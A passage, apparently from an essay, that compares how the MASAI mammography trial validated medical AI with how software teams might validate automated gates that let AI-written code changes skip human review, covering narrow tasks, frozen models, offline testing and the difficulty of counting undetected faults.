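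| Continued monitoring | Registry and later screening rounds | Dashboard; experts propose random re-reading | Fault reports and renewed checks after changes | Possible if people keep reviewing a sample |

Writing correct code is a much broader task than any the medical systems perform, and a good record on formatting changes is no evidence of reliability on changes to payments. A team can narrow the task by choosing which changes qualify for less human review, as Meta does with runbooks that each cover one routine job.

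A team can keep its system fixed, but models improve quickly. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara throughout, and nearly five years passed between the first scans and the final results. A software team that froze its coding model for that long would miss several generations of better ones. *Who moved my scan?* argues that the cost of reassessing approved medical AI almost always leads companies to avoid retraining it once it is in use. A team could instead freeze the model for a few months and repeat a smaller test before each upgrade, but a smaller test could certify only thresholds that need relatively few cases.

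Testing a score in the setting where it will be used is easier in software than in medicine. A team can run a gate on thousands of past changes overnight, then try it on new ones without letting it merge anything, as Vercel did at first. It could also randomly assign eligible changes to human review or to the gate, as the MASAI trial did with women, though neither Meta nor Vercel did so.

Finding out which accepted changes were faulty is the hardest condition to meet. Sweden's cancer registry records a woman's cancer even if every radiologist missed it, so the researchers could count missed cancers in both groups. No such registry exists for software faults, and counting reverts misses many of them. A team can improve its records by tracing every bug fix back to the original change, but it still can't count bugs nobody has found. Monitoring is also limited by this problem, since it works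 best for faults that appear soon after release.

Some kinds of AI-written change come close to meeting all five conditions, such as replacing calls to an old programming interface with calls to a new one that should behave identically. The job is narrow, a frozen model can do it, and a team can compare the program's behaviour before and after each change. Automating that comparison can catch many mistakes that would otherwise take months to appear. A new feature has no earlier behaviour to compare with, so the team depends much more on its tests and on someone understanding what the feature should do.
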